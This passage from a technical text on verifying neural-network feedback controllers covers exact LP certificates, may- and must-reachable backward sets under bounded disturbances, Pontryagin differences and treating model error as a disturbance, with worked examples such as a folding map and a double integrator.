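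Gokavarapu proves that the checkers never accept a false claim. If the numbers in the inequalities are fractions, a certificate made of fractions exists for every inequality that holds throughout a non-empty polyhedron. For an empty polyhedron in d dimensions, some certificate has at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. With two state variables, three inequalities are therefore enough to prove a piece empty, even if hundreds describe it. The check then takes nine multiplications.

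Multipliers from a floating-point solver rarely satisfy λᵀG = 0 exactly. A program can use the solver's answer only to find which multipliers are nonzero, then solve a small system of equations for their values as exact fractions.

The number of certificates is a bigger problem than their size. For a controller with five inputs and 300 neurons, a typical region has about 290 redundant inequalities, and deleting each one requires its own certificate. Gokavarapu's examples have at most two neurons, and the paper reports no implementation or running times, so it is unclear how much the certificates would slow down a large enumeration. The certificates also cover only individual linear programs. To prove that a walk is complete, a checker would have to confirm in exact arithmetic that every facet of every listed region leads to another listed region.

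Strict inequalities need extra care. To rule out a safety margin m < 0, Gokavarapu shows that m ≤ −1/12 is impossible, but m could still lie between −1/12 and 0. The second kind of certificate excludes these values by proving m ≥ 0 directly. The pieces of a backward set don't have this problem, because all their inequalities are non-strict.

### States that may reach the target and states that must

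A disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, changes the closed loop to

x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x) + w,

where w can be any vector in a known bounded set W. Each state now has many possible successors. An unsafe target calls for the states from which at least one trajectory reaches it, which Akinwande and colleagues call the may-reachable set. A goal calls for the states from which every trajectory reaches it, the must-reachable set.

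An earlier paper by the same group, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, used the must definition for both goal and unsafe targets, which is a mistake for the unsafe ones. If a west wind would cause a collision from some state but an east wind would not, that state is outside the must set, so the check would miss the danger.

Rakovic and colleagues give a general formula for the must set when the controller is still free to choose u. Let Y contain all allowed pairs (x, u), let Γ contain all allowed triples (x, u, w), and let Φ contain the triples whose next state lies in the target. Then

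Σ = Y ∖ Proj(Γ ∖ Φ),

where Proj drops w from each triple. The must set is the projection of Σ onto the states. If the controller is fixed, u is no longer a variable, so Γ and Φ contain pairs (x, w) and the formula becomes

must set = X ∖ Proj(Γ ∖ Φ).

Φ is a preimage, so the region-by-region method described earlier can compute it. Γ ∖ Φ contains the pairs in which the disturbance makes the system miss the target. Projecting this set onto the states gives every state from which some disturbance can cause a miss, and subtracting these from X leaves the states from which the system always reaches the target. The may set is simpler, because it is the projection of Γ ∩ Φ onto the states.

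The formula also covers disturbances that depend on the state, but its set differences can create a huge number of pieces. Suppose Φ consists of ten polyhedra with six inequalities each. Subtracting them one after another from a single polyhedron could split it into as many as 6¹⁰ parts, or about 60 million. The subtraction takes place in the combined space of states and disturbances, which has four dimensions if there are two of each. Most of the parts would be empty, since 60 hyperplanes divide that space into at most 523,686 cells, but that is still far more than the 1,831 cells that 60 lines can create in a plane.

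### Shrinking or enlarging the target

There is a much simpler way to compute the must set if the target is convex and the range of w does not depend on the state. For a target Hy ≤ h, the next state satisfies row i for every disturbance exactly when the undisturbed next state satisfies

Hᵢy ≤ hᵢ − (the largest value of Hᵢw over W).

If W is a polyhedron, finding this largest value takes one linear program per row. The must set is the ordinary preimage of the smaller target, so no set differences are needed. Kerrigan and colleagues call the smaller target a Pontryagin difference. For the may set, the target instead grows to include every y for which y + w is in the original target for some w in W.

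For example, a disturbance might change each coordinate of the double integrator with u = −ReLU(p + v) by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the target is |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, the must set is the preimage of the square |p| ≤ 0.9, |v| ≤ 0.9, and the may set is the preimage of the square |p| ≤ 1.1, |v| ≤ 1.1. Their areas are 4.86 and 7.26, compared with 6 for the backward set without disturbance.

The second backward step is harder because the set to shrink is now a union. Here the two pieces of the must set share an edge through the origin. Shrinking each piece separately removes a band on both sides of this edge, including the origin. But the origin belongs in the two-step must set, because one step from the origin leads to a state within 0.1 of it in each coordinate, and all such states are in the one-step must set. Shrinking the pieces separately is therefore safe for a goal but not exact.

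Kerrigan and colleagues shrink a union exactly by taking its complement, enlarging the complement by −W, and taking the complement of the result. For [0, 1] ∪ [1, 2] and a disturbance of up to 0.1, this gives [0.1, 1.9], while shrinking the intervals separately would leave a gap around 1. However, computing complements again requires set differences, with their rounding errors. The complement of a closed polyhedron has strict inequalities, so Kerrigan and colleagues add the boundary and consider the resulting error insignificant.

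Hybrid zonotopes handle may sets easily, because w adds only a few continuous variables to the description. Must sets are difficult even for constrained zonotopes, which are hybrid zonotopes without binary variables and are always convex. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) uses inner and outer approximations of the Pontryagin difference to keep the computation tractable. An engineer can check whether every starting state reaches a polyhedral goal without computing the must set, by including the disturbances in a mixed-integer linear program and maximizing the violation of each target inequality.

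### When the model is not the machine

Vincent and Schwager computed their backward sets for the oscillator and the taxiing aircraft, and their control invariant set for the pendulum, from networks trained to imitate the real dynamics. The oscillator's computed region of attraction appears to approach the true one as they add steps, but they compare the two only visually and give no error bound. For the taxiing aircraft, one network replaces the camera, predicting the picture from the aircraft's position and heading. Vincent and Schwager adapted it from other researchers' models, which were trained on flight simulator images. A real picture also depends on things like light and weather, so the 51-step sets are exact for the combined network but not for an aircraft on a runway.

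A linear plant model is often an approximation too. Linearizing the pendulum about its upright position replaces sin θ with θ. In a simple model with 0.1-second steps, the resulting error in the next angular velocity is at most 0.0044 radians per second if θ stays within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of upright. If θ can be as large as one radian, the error can reach 0.16 radians per second.

An engineer who can bound the model error can treat it as a disturbance. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses the same idea for a different approximation error, adding a term e from an "error ball" E to each step. Suppose the real next state always differs from Ax + Bπ(x) by some e in E. Then the real system enters the target from every state where all e in E lead into it, and only from states where at least one does. The real backward set therefore lies between the model's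 must and may sets, as long as the trajectories stay where the error bound holds.

E can also include rounding in the computer that runs the controller, and sensor noise if a bound on the controller's gain limits the noise's effect on the control input. The nearly switching controller above would have a very large E, because a sensor error of 10⁻⁷ could change its control input by 1.

Even a small error can make a detailed backward set useless. Take the folding loop again, where x⁺ = 2x for x ≤ 0.5 and x⁺ = 2 − 2x above that, with the target [0.6, 0.8]. Suppose the model can be wrong by up to 0.01 at each step:

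| Steps | Intervals without error | Length of each | Length in the must set | Length in the may set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.025 | 0.0075 | 0.0425 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0125 | empty | 0.03125 |

Computing more backward steps is useful only while the model is accurate enough. In this example, after four steps, no state is certain to be in the target, and after six, the may set contains every state in [0, 1]. An exact program could still list the million intervals for 20 steps, but the must set would be empty unless the model error were below about 10⁻⁷.

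Finding a reliable error bound is difficult because tests only show the errors that occurred during them. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) uses reachset-conformant identification, which chooses the disturbance set so that the model's reachable sets contain the measured behaviour. The paper also points out that if a discrete-time model holds the disturbance constant during each step but the real disturbance varies, the computed forward set is only an inner approximation. W therefore has to cover everything that a varying disturbance can do within one step. A discrete-time backward set also does not rule out a collision between two sampling times.

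For nonlinear plants, Akinwande and colleagues compute approximate sets rather than exact ones. They enclose the nonlinear functions between piecewise linear bounds, then compute outer approximations of may sets for unsafe targets and inner approximations of must sets for goals.
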